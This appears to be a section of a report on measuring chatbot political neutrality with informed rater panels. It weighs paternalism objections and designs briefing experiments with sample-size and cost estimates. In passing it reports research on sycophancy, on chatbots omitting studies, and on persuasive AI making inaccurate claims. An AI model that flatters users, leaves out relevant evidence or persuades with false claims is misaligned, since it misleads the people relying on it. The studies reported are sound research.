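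## Is it paternalistic to set first reactions aside?

Suppose the opponent of the $15 minimum wage complains that a chatbot's reply shortchanges his side, and the developer answers that a panel of well-briefed opponents thought the reply was fine. He might ask what business the developer has telling him how he would feel if he knew more. Paternalism means overriding or discounting a person's own choice or judgement for that person's good, and his objection has five steps:

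1. People are entitled to judge for themselves whether an answer treats them fairly.
2. A developer who relies on informed approval discounts the judgement they actually make.
3. The developer does this because somebody else thinks that judgement is defective.
4. It wrongs people to discount a judgement they are entitled to make because somebody else thinks it defective.
5. So a developer who relies on informed approval wrongs them.

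The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject one of the first four steps. The second step is doubtful for the people on the panel, because a rater who reads a briefing and lowers her score has revised her own judgement. But most users will never sit on a panel, and the developer sets their reactions aside in favour of other people's.

### Dworkin's three conditions

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin suggests that an act is paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy without their consent, and is done only because the actor believes it will promote that person's welfare, interests or values.

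A test panel doesn't fit this description. Raters agree to take part, they can leave, and nobody restricts what they think or do afterwards. Briefing them may not be for their own good either. If the supporter of the $15 minimum likes a reply that misuses a forecast against her opponent, briefing her protects the opponent. Dworkin's original essay, *Paternalism*, starts from John Stuart Mill's principle that only self-protection justifies interfering with someone's liberty. That principle restricts interference for a person's own benefit but allows it to protect others.

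Users are in a different position, because the developer never asked for their consent. It is less clear whether a chatbot's default answer interferes with them. It resembles what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler call a nudge, such as putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria. Diners can still choose cake, and a user who gets a two-sided reply can still ask for a one-sided one. Dworkin doubts that many nudges interfere with liberty, and gives the warning on a cigarette packet as an example of one that doesn't. *Internal and External Paternalism* has a wider definition that also covers interference with a person's decision-making. A default that selects which arguments about the minimum wage a voter reads could meet that definition, especially if few users ask for a different version.

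But a chatbot must have some default, just as the cafeteria has to put the fruit somewhere. A developer who trains on raw approval also chooses which arguments people read without their consent, so the lack of consent counts equally against both standards. Only the developer's motives could separate them, and those are probably mixed. It may want to be fair to both sides, leave users better informed, and keep its customers. Dworkin admits that the word "only" in his third condition may be too strict for cases of mixed motives.

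If the developer is acting partly for the user's own good, it matters what is being corrected. Dworkin calls paternalism weak if it deals only with mistakes about facts or means, and strong if it also overrides people's aims. A weak paternalist may stop a man from jumping out of a window if he expects to float, but not if he is jumping because he values spontaneity. Telling the supporter about the misused forecast is weak paternalism. Discounting her rating because she resents hearing the other side would be strong paternalism, which is much harder to defend.

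### A low estimate of someone's judgement

Other philosophers think the wrong in paternalism has little to do with restricting choices, so most of this reply doesn't apply to their version of the objection. For Jonathan Quong, paternalism centres on a negative judgement about another person's ability to advance their own interests, and treating an adult as lacking that ability, even briefly, diminishes their moral status. Seana Shiffrin goes further in an essay on contract law. On her view, I can act paternalistically by taking over a matter that is rightly yours because I think my judgement is better, even if I am not doing it for your good. A developer who did that to users could not excuse it by saying it was trying to be fair to their opponents.

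Cholbi (2016) notes that the standard definition of paternalism doesn't specify which of a person's capacities it interferes with, and that Mill's wording allows two answers. If the only capacity at stake is acting freely, using an informed panel doesn't interfere with anyone. If people's power to judge for themselves is also at stake, users may have a complaint even though they can say and read whatever they like.

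One reply to Quong is that people can lack information without lacking ability. Jurors don't feel insulted when a court makes them hear the evidence before they vote. People also have good reasons not to study most policies. As James Fishkin points out, one vote among millions makes too little difference to justify hours of reading. So saying that a busy person hasn't read the research on wages doesn't insult her intelligence.

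Critics also ask how a well-supported belief about somebody's abilities could be morally wrong merely because of its content. Volberg (2015), in *Implications of Paternalism and Buck-passing*, argues that if we have a duty to reduce the amount of wrong in the world, Quong's account would place impossible demands on us, because we can hardly avoid noticing that other people make mistakes.

Both replies are weaker against Shiffrin, who objects to taking over what belongs to someone else, so a developer has to work out what belongs to the user. The supporter has no such claim over what the chatbot tells strangers, but it is up to her to judge whether a reply contains her own reasons. An informed panel that overrode her on that question would be taking over a judgement that belongs to her.

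Shiffrin's main example also gives the developer a partial defence. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a grossly one-sided contract. Shiffrin argues that a court may do this because it doesn't want to help one person exploit another, rather than to protect the signer from her own bad decision. Similarly, a developer can refuse to give out a reply that misuses a forecast, however many people like it, because it doesn't want to mislead anyone, and this reason implies nothing about users' competence.

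### Improving people's beliefs without asking them

If a developer wants to improve what people believe, it may be engaging in epistemic paternalism, a term the philosopher Alvin Goldman introduced in 1991. His standard example is a judge who keeps hearsay or a defendant's past crimes from the jury. Normally, someone who controls the evidence on a question should share everything relevant that they can easily provide. Goldman argued that withholding some of it can be justified if doing so makes people more likely to reach the truth.

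A briefing can be paternalistic even though it gives people evidence instead of hiding it. Jackson, in *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?*, shows that giving people information can be paternalistic, for instance if a doctor tells a patient about a condition she asked not to know about. Changing the emphasis or the order of the evidence can be too, since the order often affects what people conclude. Anyone who writes a briefing on the minimum wage has to choose what to include, what to emphasise and what order to put it in.

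Jackson treats interference as a matter of degree. A talkative neighbour or a friend who hands you a book interferes only mildly. Deliberately leaving out facts is more serious, and threats and brainwashing are the most serious. She suggests that only intentional and significant interference should count. An hour of reading that raters have agreed to is close to being handed a book by a friend, unless the writer has left out facts to steer them.

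In *Epistemic Paternalism*, Ahlstrom-Vij (2013) defends intervening in people's reasoning more than they would like. We are prone to bias and overrate our own reasoning, so each of us sees why others should take advice but not why we should. Help that people have to ask for will therefore miss many of those who need it. For example, a campaigner who is certain she already knows the evidence on wages probably won't open an optional briefing. But the argument also applies to developers, who are just as likely to be overconfident, including about whether their briefing is balanced.

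As Jackson explains, Ahlstrom-Vij thinks interference is justified only if it improves people's beliefs and the other reasons bearing on the case permit it. A chatbot that made everyone read ten pages before answering a question about taxes might well improve its users' beliefs. But it would also waste their time and drive most of them to a competitor, so it would fail the second condition. The same ten pages might be acceptable for a paid panel.

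### Is there a true preference to find?

The economist Robert Sugden argues that before asking whether we may correct people's preferences, we should ask whether a correct version exists. Many behavioural economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning power and perfect self-control. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue that this method assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside each person's psychology, and that nobody has shown such an agent exists.

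In one experiment, students put a price on a coffee mug. Those choosing between a mug and money valued it at a median of $3.12. Those who were first given the mug and then named a selling price wanted $7.12. Both groups faced the same outcomes, a mug or some money, so the gap looks irrational. But the experiment doesn't show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

Then they imagine a man called Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. With perfect information, reasoning and self-control, Joe becomes SuperReasoner, who knows exactly how much pleasure the cake will give him and how much good the fruit will do. He may still find that neither is better overall. If he then takes whichever is in front, he has made no error of reasoning.

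Some ratings of AI answers may be like this. The person who gave two very different scores to the same neutral reply about Kanye West may not have been mistaken either time, and perhaps no amount of reading about him would make one score the true one.

But Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plain mistakes. Energy companies sell the same electricity on different tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest, although they surely want to pay less. The supporter made this kind of mistake when she approved of the reply that misused the forecast. Deciding how much of the reply should cover job losses is more like choosing between cake and fruit. Sugden's argument therefore gives a developer reason to doubt that a briefing will reveal what raters "really" think about balance, but no reason to ignore what they say once they know about the forecast.

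An informed panel also differs from the method he attacks. Those economists calculate what an imaginary person would want, whereas a panel consists of real people, so the developer can find out whether their ratings depend on which side's evidence they read first.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose account of preferences was one of the targets of Infante and colleagues' critique, questioned both its psychology and its conclusion that policy should help people make choices instead of satisfying purified preferences. In their reply, *On the Econ within* (2016), Infante and colleagues acknowledged that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they were criticising. If we accept their conclusion despite his objections, a developer should help users choose, for example by making it easy to request sources or the other side's best case. That is a good idea under any standard, but the developer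 still has to decide what users see before they choose anything.

### The people who were not in the room

Cristina Lafont worries about people who never had the chance to deliberate. In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017), she criticizes the proposal to give political power to mini-publics, which are small panels of randomly chosen citizens, including the samples in Deliberative Polls. She says supporters want a panel to be both a mirror of the public and a filter that removes ignorance. Lafont objects that "Democracies are stuck with the people they have." She argues that filtering makes the panel a worse mirror, because participants often end up thinking differently from everyone else, which was the purpose of the exercise, and so can no longer claim to speak for the public.

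A citizen who stayed at home also can't assume that she would have agreed with the panel's majority. The minority heard the same evidence and came to the opposite conclusion, and she might have joined them. Accepting the result anyway is what Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, calls blind deference. Deference is blind in this sense if you have no reason to expect the decision to match the one you would have made with the relevant information. If you know nothing about pensions but leave the decision to a party that shares your values, you aren't deferring blindly. But if the decision could go either way, your deference is blind even if you chose it freely.

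This claim is a little too strong. If 65% of a representative panel favours a proposal, a citizen who knows nothing else about herself has a 65% chance of ending up in favour. But if she has firm religious or economic views that most of the panel lacks, she can learn very little from the overall percentage.

Fishkin replies with an example from Japan, which in 2011 was considering replacing its state pension with individual investment accounts. In a Deliberative Poll, support fell from 69% to 29% once participants understood that they would bear the investment risk. People who hadn't taken part could judge whether that reason persuaded them too, so they did not have to follow blindly. The government also had to act on some reading of public opinion. An ordinary poll leaves out nearly everyone as well, and it measures what people think after hearing a few headlines. Fishkin's more ambitious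 answer is Deliberation Day, a paid national holiday on which the whole electorate could take part in such discussions.

Another answer, from the political theorist Robert Goodin, is that a citizen who defers to majorities because she has concluded, after thinking about it, that they are the most likely to be right is relying on her own judgement. Lafont objects that a decision can be correct and still conflict with her values, and that she can't make it her own without knowing the reasons for it. If she learns that a majority favours gene editing in embryos, she still doesn't know whether they think it harmless or think the benefits outweigh the risks, so she can't tell which of her other beliefs would have to change. If she reads the panel's reasons and agrees with them, Lafont says, she is trusting herself and no longer the panel. Lafont and Fishkin disagree less here than they seem to,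 since both want the reasons to reach the public.

Her objection is about laws, which is partly why it is weaker against a chatbot. Citizens owe one another reasons for laws because they force one another to obey them, but a chatbot's answer about the minimum wage doesn't force anyone to do anything.

Maximum equal approval also gives a separate figure for each side. If an opponent hears that 70% of briefed opponents approved of a reply, he has more reason to expect that he would approve than if the figure came from a mixed panel. A survey by James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien, which Lafont discusses, suggests that people look for this kind of reassurance. Respondents wanted a citizens' panel to include enough people who resembled them on the trait relevant to the issue, though they also wanted members from the opposing camp. The 70% figure would reassure the opponent less if it covered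 only people who were still opponents after the briefing, because he might have changed sides himself.

Lafont herself welcomes some uses of mini-publics. If a panel's conclusions differ from majority opinion, campaigners can use the difference to get the majority to reconsider, as long as nobody treats the panel's conclusions as final. A developer could follow this advice by publishing the gap between raw and informed approval along with the raters' reasons, so that users could judge those reasons for themselves.

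### When information moves one side more

Suppose conservatives rate a reply about immigration 0.55 on first reading and liberals rate it 0.65. After a briefing, both groups rate it 0.65. The developer can now call the reply neutral, but only because conservatives changed their minds. A conservative who still finds it slanted will take this to mean that only his side needed educating, and he will probably distrust whoever wrote the briefing.

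The unequal shift doesn't show that the briefing was biased, because accurate information would also move conservatives more if they had more mistaken beliefs about this subject. But a slanted briefing could produce the same numbers, and one that misled both sides equally would produce a reassuringly even shift. The developer therefore has to defend the briefing on its content rather than on the size of the shifts.

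The party that moves further can also vary by issue. In Dallas, Republicans moved further than Democrats on refugees, while Democrats moved further on the minimum wage and baby bonds. The effect on the chatbot can be the opposite of what critics expect, because a side gains under the formula if the briefing makes it harder to please.

Many people will nevertheless judge the method by who gains from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments by Craig Fox and David Tannenbaum in which people on the left mostly supported nudges when they were illustrated with a liberal aim and opposed them when the aim was conservative. People on the right did the opposite. A developer that adopted informed approval only for immigration would find it very hard to persuade conservatives that it was acting on principle. It would have a better case if it had committed to the same procedure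 on twenty issues before knowing which side each briefing would move.

### The opposite charge

Relying on first reactions can also be insulting. A developer might assume that users will never look at the evidence, and so train the chatbot on whatever pleases them at a glance. That developer has a lower opinion of users than one who briefs raters before asking for their judgment. The participants in Dallas changed their minds about trade and refugees within a weekend, so developers have little reason to assume that ordinary people can't learn.

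Training a chatbot on first reactions also rewards flattery, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o, and can teach it to leave out a study whose absence few readers would notice. Dworkin counts withholding information that a person has a right to have as a clear case of interference. If the developer only wants high ratings, the omission isn't paternalistic, but it is hardly more respectful, since it isn't even meant for the users' own good.

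Still, a developer can choose raw approval without looking down on anyone. It may want to know how people will react to a reply under the conditions in which they will read it. And respecting someone's ability to learn doesn't mean she must spend an evening studying carbon taxes, since she may have sensibly decided to use the time for something else.

### Offering, requiring and overruling

Offering raters a briefing is hardly paternalistic. They can ignore it, and the offer implies only that they may not have seen the evidence. The practical difficulty is that if careful raters accept and overconfident ones decline, or if more supporters than opponents accept, the developer will be comparing two groups that differ in more than their opinion of the minimum wage.

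Requiring raters to read the briefing solves that problem with only a minor moral drawback. People who know about the requirement before they sign up have consented to it, much like the crowdworkers who had to search for evidence before rating news articles. They also still reach their own verdict, since nobody tells them what to conclude. The requirement would become objectionable if the organisers hid the purpose of the reading or refused to pay people who stopped halfway. It needn't imply a low opinion of anyone if economists and novices have to read the same pages.

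The objection is strongest when a company overrules users' complaints by citing an informed panel. The opponent who complained about the chatbot never joined the panel, saw the briefing or agreed to be bound by the result. Any standard overrules somebody, but under raw approval the company would tell him only that most people on his side liked the reply. Under informed approval, it would also tell him that his opinion counts for less because he knows less, which is close to what Quong objects to. If he complains that the reply leaves out his own reasons for opposing the policy, Shiffrin's objection applies as well.

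Mill's example of a damaged bridge suggests a better way to use the panel. A man is about to cross, and we can't warn him because we don't speak his language. We may stop him to find out whether he knows about the damage, but if he knows and still wants to cross, we must let him. Dworkin calls this soft paternalism. A company can warn its users, so it has even less reason to overrule them. It could show the opponent the evidence that changed the panel's minds and ask whether he still objects. If he does, his complaint is now informed, and the company should count it with the panel's ratings. If he says a figure is wrong, someone should check it, whatever percentage of the panel approved.

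## How could a test measure informed approval, and who decides what raters are told?

Before a company can cite an informed panel's approval, somebody has to write the panel's briefing. If the briefing is slanted, the panel's approval will probably be slanted too, so a researcher needs a neutral briefing to test whether another text is neutral. She could ask people on both sides whether they approve of the briefing, but if first reactions are unreliable, those people would need a briefing too, and each new briefing would raise the same problem.

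Someone must also check the briefing given to raters, but this regress is less serious than it may seem because a briefing is much easier to check than a chatbot. One briefing on the minimum wage can be used to rate every answer on the subject, so its writers can spend weeks on it, while a chatbot writes each reply in seconds. The briefing may still be slanted, but its writers can publish it with its sources before rating begins, so critics have a fixed document to examine.

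### How deliberative polls write their briefings

For America in One Room, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab and its partner Helena gave participants a 60-page booklet on five issues. Policy experts from across the political spectrum prepared and vetted it, and an advisory council of 15 people with differing politics was responsible for its accuracy and balance.

Participants could also question the experts to find out what the booklet had left out. Someone who reads a briefing at home has no such chance to hear it challenged.

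In the Stanford Woods Institute document, the organisers of the later poll on climate change defend their briefing against the charge of bias by saying that "the proof is in the evaluations by participants". Among Democrats, 88% said the briefing had helped them clarify their position, compared with 80% of Republicans and 75% of independents. The parties differed more on the expert sessions, which 87% of Democrats and 67% of Republicans found valuable.

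These are good ratings, but a one-sided text can also help people clarify their position. The organisers say they also asked about balance and that participants rated the event very highly. Even so, participants would have had trouble noticing that a study was missing if neither the booklet nor the experts mentioned it. Their approval of the briefing has the same weakness as raw approval of a chatbot's answer, though the vetting gives some protection that a chatbot's answer lacks.

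### Who should write it?

One solution is to let each side write its own case instead of looking for a neutral author. For the minimum wage, a researcher might ask a trade union and an association of small businesses for 1,000 words each, citing whatever sources they trust. This partly addresses Larry Sanger's complaint that a list of approved sources settles disputes in advance. Public consultation surveys already work in a similar way. According to Participedia, people go online individually, read a briefing and the arguments for and against a proposal, and then make a recommendation.

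But the union may write better than the business association. The two may also contradict each other about what a study found, and a reader with 15 minutes can't tell who is right. Letting each side reply to the other would expose some errors. Giving both sides equal length can also make a weak factual claim look as well supported as a strong one. And someone still has to choose the union and the association, and other groups on the same side might have made a different case.

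If each side had a veto over a shared text, it could remove claims that are merely inconvenient as well as those it considers misleading. Suppose a draft contains 20 findings, and each side removes the six that hurt it most. If no finding hurts both sides, eight remain, and they are the ones least likely to change anybody's mind about a chatbot's answer. The study that the chatbot left out would probably be among the 12 removed. Letting each side add replies is safer than letting it delete findings, because raters would then see both the finding and the objection to it.

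Ordinary citizens could draft the briefings instead. *Designing a Personal Voting Guide* builds on the Citizens' Initiative Review, in which a small panel of voters studies a ballot measure and summarises it for everyone else. The paper proposes a way to produce key findings and arguments for and against at a larger scale, and would let users adjust the guide to their values and the sources they trust. Such adjustments could help voters but would spoil a test of neutrality, because if supporters and opponents had read different briefings, a gap in their approval might come from the briefings rather than the AI's answer.

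If raters search for information themselves, no one has to write a briefing for them. But search results can mislead people into believing false stories, as happened in the experiments on news articles, and what each rater reads would then depend on the search engine.

A researcher can also commission several briefings and assign raters to them at random. She doesn't need to know which briefing is neutral if an answer does equally well under all of them. The invented numbers below are supporters' approval of each of two answers minus opponents' approval.

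| Who wrote the briefing | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Advocates for each side | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| University economists | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| A panel of citizens | 0.00 | −0.09 |

Answer 1 is close to balanced whichever briefing people read. Answer 2 has a smaller average gap, 0.01 compared with about 0.02, but only because two large gaps in opposite directions cancel out. A researcher who had used only the economists' briefing would have preferred Answer 2. Comparing briefings can't reveal a fact that all three omit, and it triples the number of raters, so it makes most sense for issues where people dispute the evidence most.

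For most issues, each side should probably write its own case and have a right of reply, and someone outside the AI company should choose the authors and publish everything. A company that chose the authors would be influencing a test of its own AI. A government agency would have a similar conflict of interest on any policy it was promoting.

### May an AI supply the information?

An AI could draft a briefing in minutes and answer each rater's questions about it. Much of the evidence on how such conversations affect people comes from experiments in which the AI was trying to persuade them.

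*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Hause Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature*. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by two or three points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. The effect was larger among people who had opposed that candidate. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect was more than ten points.

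Lin's team told the chatbots to stick to facts, and most of their claims were accurate. But in all three countries studied, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-wing ones. According to Nature Asia's press release about the research, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the results may not carry over to ordinary use. For a briefing, the uneven errors are more worrying than the size of the effect. If an AI-written briefing describes one side's evidence less accurately, raters on both sides will judge the chatbot's answer against a distorted account of the issue.

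In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied what makes such conversations persuasive. They had 76,977 people in Britain talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by 9.4 points in the average condition. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use stories or moral appeals. Each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

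Telling models to argue with information also made some of them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was given this instruction, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

| | Average condition | Most persuasive settings |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Change among people who had disagreed | 15.2 points | 26.5 points |
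| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

The false claims don't seem to be why the models were persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Models that produce many claims quickly may just get more of them wrong. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but a rater who has heard 22 claims in a few minutes still can't check them.

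Conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from GPT-4o, and 52% more persuasive than one from GPT-4.5. This is a reason to brief raters with a document, because the briefing is meant to inform their judgement of an answer, not to change their opinion of the policy. A document also gives every rater the same information, which experts can check beforehand.

More recent models can be more persuasive than very skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders who included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could earn cash prizes, but the AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than they did. Among people who had opposed the position the AI argued for, 48% ended up supporting it. A slanted AI briefer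 could therefore change which side raters are on, as well as what each side thinks of the answer.

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to about the same length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had since coached. If an AI answers raters' questions in a test, researchers could set similar limits to give raters time to think about each claim. This would reduce the AI's influence but wouldn't correct a slant in its answers.

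Results are more reassuring when people use a chatbot to look things up. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* reports trials in which 2,858 people in Britain researched subjects such as immigration and climate change with either a chatbot or a search engine. Belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell by almost the same amount in both groups, even when the researchers had told the chatbot to be more persuasive. The trials used a few models for short sessions and measured knowledge of particular claims, which a chatbot could improve while still choosing facts that favour one side.

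One side may also trust the chatbot less. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics by arguing for the view most academic economists hold, and it was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. If conservatives suspect the chatbot of leaning left, they may discount what it tells them about wages. The supposedly informed group would then include conservatives who were unconvinced by the information that liberals had accepted.

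An AI could therefore help draft the briefing and answer questions from a document that both sides have checked. The voter guide that Stanford Impact Labs describes used Ballotpedia in this way. The tested company's own model should not be used, because its briefing could leave out the same things as the answer being rated. A researcher could check whether the format matters by giving some raters the chatbot and others the document. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher used this design for California's official voter guide, then quizzed people on what they had learned.

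### An experiment with three groups

A researcher could test whether information changes which answers count as neutral by recruiting supporters and opponents of a policy and recording their positions, with "don't know" as an option. She would then randomly assign the people on each side to three groups.

Raters in the first arm rate the answers on first reading, which gives raw approval. Those in the second read the briefing, take a short quiz on it and then rate the same answers. Those in the third read the same briefing and take the same quiz, then discuss the issue in moderated, mixed groups before rating the answers in private. Comparing the first two arms shows the effect of the briefing, and comparing the second and third shows the added effect of discussion.

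The groups should discuss the policy without seeing the answers. If they debated the answers, a persuasive member could determine how the whole group rates them, and the third arm would differ from the second in more than discussion of the policy. Raters in every arm should judge both whether they approve of an answer and whether it fairly includes their view.

Some of the answers should come in two versions, one sound and one with a fault the researcher has planted. The faulty version might apply a forecast for a much larger wage increase, or omit a major study. If informed raters mark down only the faulty version, the briefing has helped them see the fault, but if they mark down both equally, it has only made them stricter. The raw scores also matter, because raters who spot the fault without the briefing don't need it for that purpose.

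She can then calculate each side's approval twice, first with people in their original groups and then grouped by their final position, because some will have changed sides.

### How many raters would it need?

The number depends on how much people on the same side disagree. Call the standard deviation of their ratings σ, and the smallest gap between the sides that the researcher wants to detect δ. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size at the usual 5% significance level, she needs on each side about

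n = 2 × (2.8)² × σ² / δ²

The figure 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. If σ is 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 1, detecting a gap of 0.05, or five points, requires about 565 raters per side for each answer. The 0.3 is an assumption that a pilot study would have to check.

Finding out whether a briefing changed the gap by five points is harder, because the researcher has to compare two gaps, each with its own sampling error. She needs about 1,130 people in each of four groups (supporters and opponents, with and without the briefing), or about 4,520 in all.

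PARETO has about 186 ratings for each kind of answer on each issue, or about 93 per side. On the same assumption, Stray and colleagues could reliably detect a gap on a single issue only if it was about 12 points or more. Over all 20 issues, there are about 1,860 ratings per side for each kind of answer. With an informed arm of that size and a new raw arm for comparison, researchers could detect an average change of about four points. But changes in opposite directions on different issues can offset each other in the average.

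Asking everyone for a rating at the start would reduce the required sample size a little. If first and second ratings correlate at 0.5, adjusting for the first reduces it from 1,130 to about 850. But someone who has already called an answer fair may stick to that verdict to seem consistent.

People who have talked together may give similar ratings, so the third arm would need up to a quarter more people if each group included six people from one side and the correlation between their ratings was 0.05.

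### What would it cost?

Stray and colleagues paid participants $2.25, and later $3, for about 12 minutes. Payments to all 7,434 participants therefore totaled at most about $22,300 before the recruitment site's fees. Paying the same number of people $15 each for an hour would cost about $111,500.

With four issues per person, as in PARETO, an hour allows 15 minutes per issue. Stating a position and rating an answer takes about three minutes, which leaves 12 minutes for the briefing, enough to read a few pages. Participants in Dallas had 12 pages on each issue and weeks to read them.

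That budget would be enough to estimate averages over the 20 issues. Detecting a five-point change for every kind of answer on every issue would take about 361,600 ratings in the informed arm alone. If each person gave four ratings, that arm would need about 90,400 people and $1.36 million, so a researcher would do better to test one or two issues and a few answers.

Adding discussion raises the cost further. The small groups in Dallas had 11 to 15 members and spent 90 minutes on each issue. If 2,260 people read for an hour and talked for 90 minutes, paying them $15 an hour would cost about $84,750 for one kind of answer on one issue. They would form nearly 190 groups of 12, each with a moderator, though software can do some of the moderating.

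Recruiting enough conservatives may be harder than covering the cost. The Berkeley team filled its places for liberals and moderates within days, then raised the payment to attract enough conservatives. If conservatives are harder to recruit for 12 minutes, an hour of reading could widen the difference, and those who agreed to it might be unusually interested in politics. They might also drop out at a different rate, which would undo some of the benefit of assigning people at random.

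### Estimating informed opinion from a quiz

Political scientists have a cheaper method that doesn't require briefing anybody. In 1996, Larry Bartels estimated how Americans would have voted in six presidential elections if they had all been well informed. He compared well-informed and badly informed voters of the same age, income, race and so on, and predicted how each badly informed voter would have voted with more knowledge. He concluded that incumbent presidents did almost five points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate. Scott Althaus later applied similar methods to opinions on policy.

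The same could work for ratings of AI answers, if the survey included a short quiz. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *K* is a person's score on the quiz, from 0 to 1, and that approval of an answer follows these lines:

supporters: 0.72 − 0.10*K*

opponents: 0.66 + 0.05*K*

With an average score of 0.4, approval is 0.68 on both sides, so the answer looks balanced. Setting *K* to 1 for everyone gives 0.62 for supporters and 0.71 for opponents, an estimated informed gap of nine points. A real analysis would also adjust for age, education and other characteristics.

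People who know a lot about politics differ from other people in ways that a survey doesn't record, which weakens the estimate. Like some of the students who watched the Beirut coverage, they may have learned mostly from their own side, so the estimate may not show how an ordinary supporter would react to a balanced briefing. A quiz is still cheap enough for any survey like PARETO to include. The results would show which answers divide informed and uninformed raters, and the researcher could spend the briefing money on those answers.

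### Discussion with an AI mediator

AI could also reduce the cost of discussion. The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built in 2024 and named after Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts a set of possible group statements, for example 32. A reward model predicts from each person's opinion how they would rank the drafts, and the system combines the predicted rankings like votes in an election. Members rank the leading statements and criticise the winner, and the system then revises it.

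One question takes about 15 minutes, which costs $3.75 per person at $15 an hour. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), which reports on 5,734 participants, people preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and participants' views often moved closer together. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% preferred the AI's statements, a modest majority.

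The system chooses a text by predicting what people who disagree will endorse. This resembles maximum equal approval, so the system is a questionable substitute for the third arm. Participants work from one another's opinions, so if none of them has heard of a study on wages, the process gives them no reason to discuss it. A procedure designed to find agreement may also bring the two sides' ratings together without improving anyone's judgement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises an objection from the critic Volpe, who argues that even Habermas did not think discussion should aim at consensus.

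The Habermas Machine might still work well after a briefing if it were told to list the best points on each side instead of writing a joint statement. It would save more time for the mediator than for the participants, who, as *Habermolt* (2026) points out, must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, but in a test of approval that would remove the people whose verdict the researcher wants.

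An AI can also improve a conversation without trying to produce agreement. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive online discussion an assistant that suggested how to phrase messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, but neither changed position on the policy. A researcher could use such conversations to separate the effect of goodwill on approval from the effect of information. If people who had a pleasant conversation but no briefing also rated balanced answers more favourably, goodwill rather than evidence would explain some of the rise in approval after deliberation.

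### Simulated raters

Stray and colleagues suggest using simulated respondents, which would be the cheapest substitute. These can work for raw approval, because PARETO contains thousands of real first reactions to check them against. There is no such collection for informed approval of AI answers, so nobody could tell whether a simulated supporter given a briefing changes her rating as a real one would. The failed attempt to reproduce South Korea's panel on nuclear reactors suggests that she might not.

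Simulations could still make a real experiment smaller. A researcher could have an AI predict every participant's rating, then use the real ratings to correct its errors. If the predictions correlate with the real ratings at *r*, she can reduce the number of participants by at most *r*², which is a quarter at *r* = 0.5 and almost two thirds at *r* = 0.8. The experiment's result doesn't depend on the AI being right, since poor predictions only make this reduction smaller. But she needs real briefed raters to find out what *r* is.

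### Which result should decide?

Once a researcher has measured both raw and informed approval, a developer needs a rule for using them. Suppose three answers receive these scores, with supporters' approval first and opponents' second.

| Answer | Raw approval | Informed approval |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.56, 0.55 |
| Q | 0.62, 0.63 | 0.66, 0.66 |
| R | 0.50, 0.52 | 0.72, 0.72 |

A developer who uses only raw approval chooses P. This rule takes the least work and predicts how most users will react, but it rewards an answer that both sides think much less of once they know more. The developer won't find this out because they never briefed anyone.

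If informed approval is the only criterion, the test selects R, which about half of ordinary readers would not approve of. R may be dense or include a finding that looks slanted to anyone who doesn't know the background. Users could reasonably object, and some would switch to a chatbot that agrees with them. The rule also gives a lot of power to whoever writes the briefing.

If researchers published both scores and the gap between them, readers could see that P loses about 15 points among informed raters and that R gains 20 or more, and could look up why. This method suits researchers who compare chatbots, but it doesn't tell a developer which answer to train for. A company could also advertise whichever score was better, unless the researchers always reported them together.

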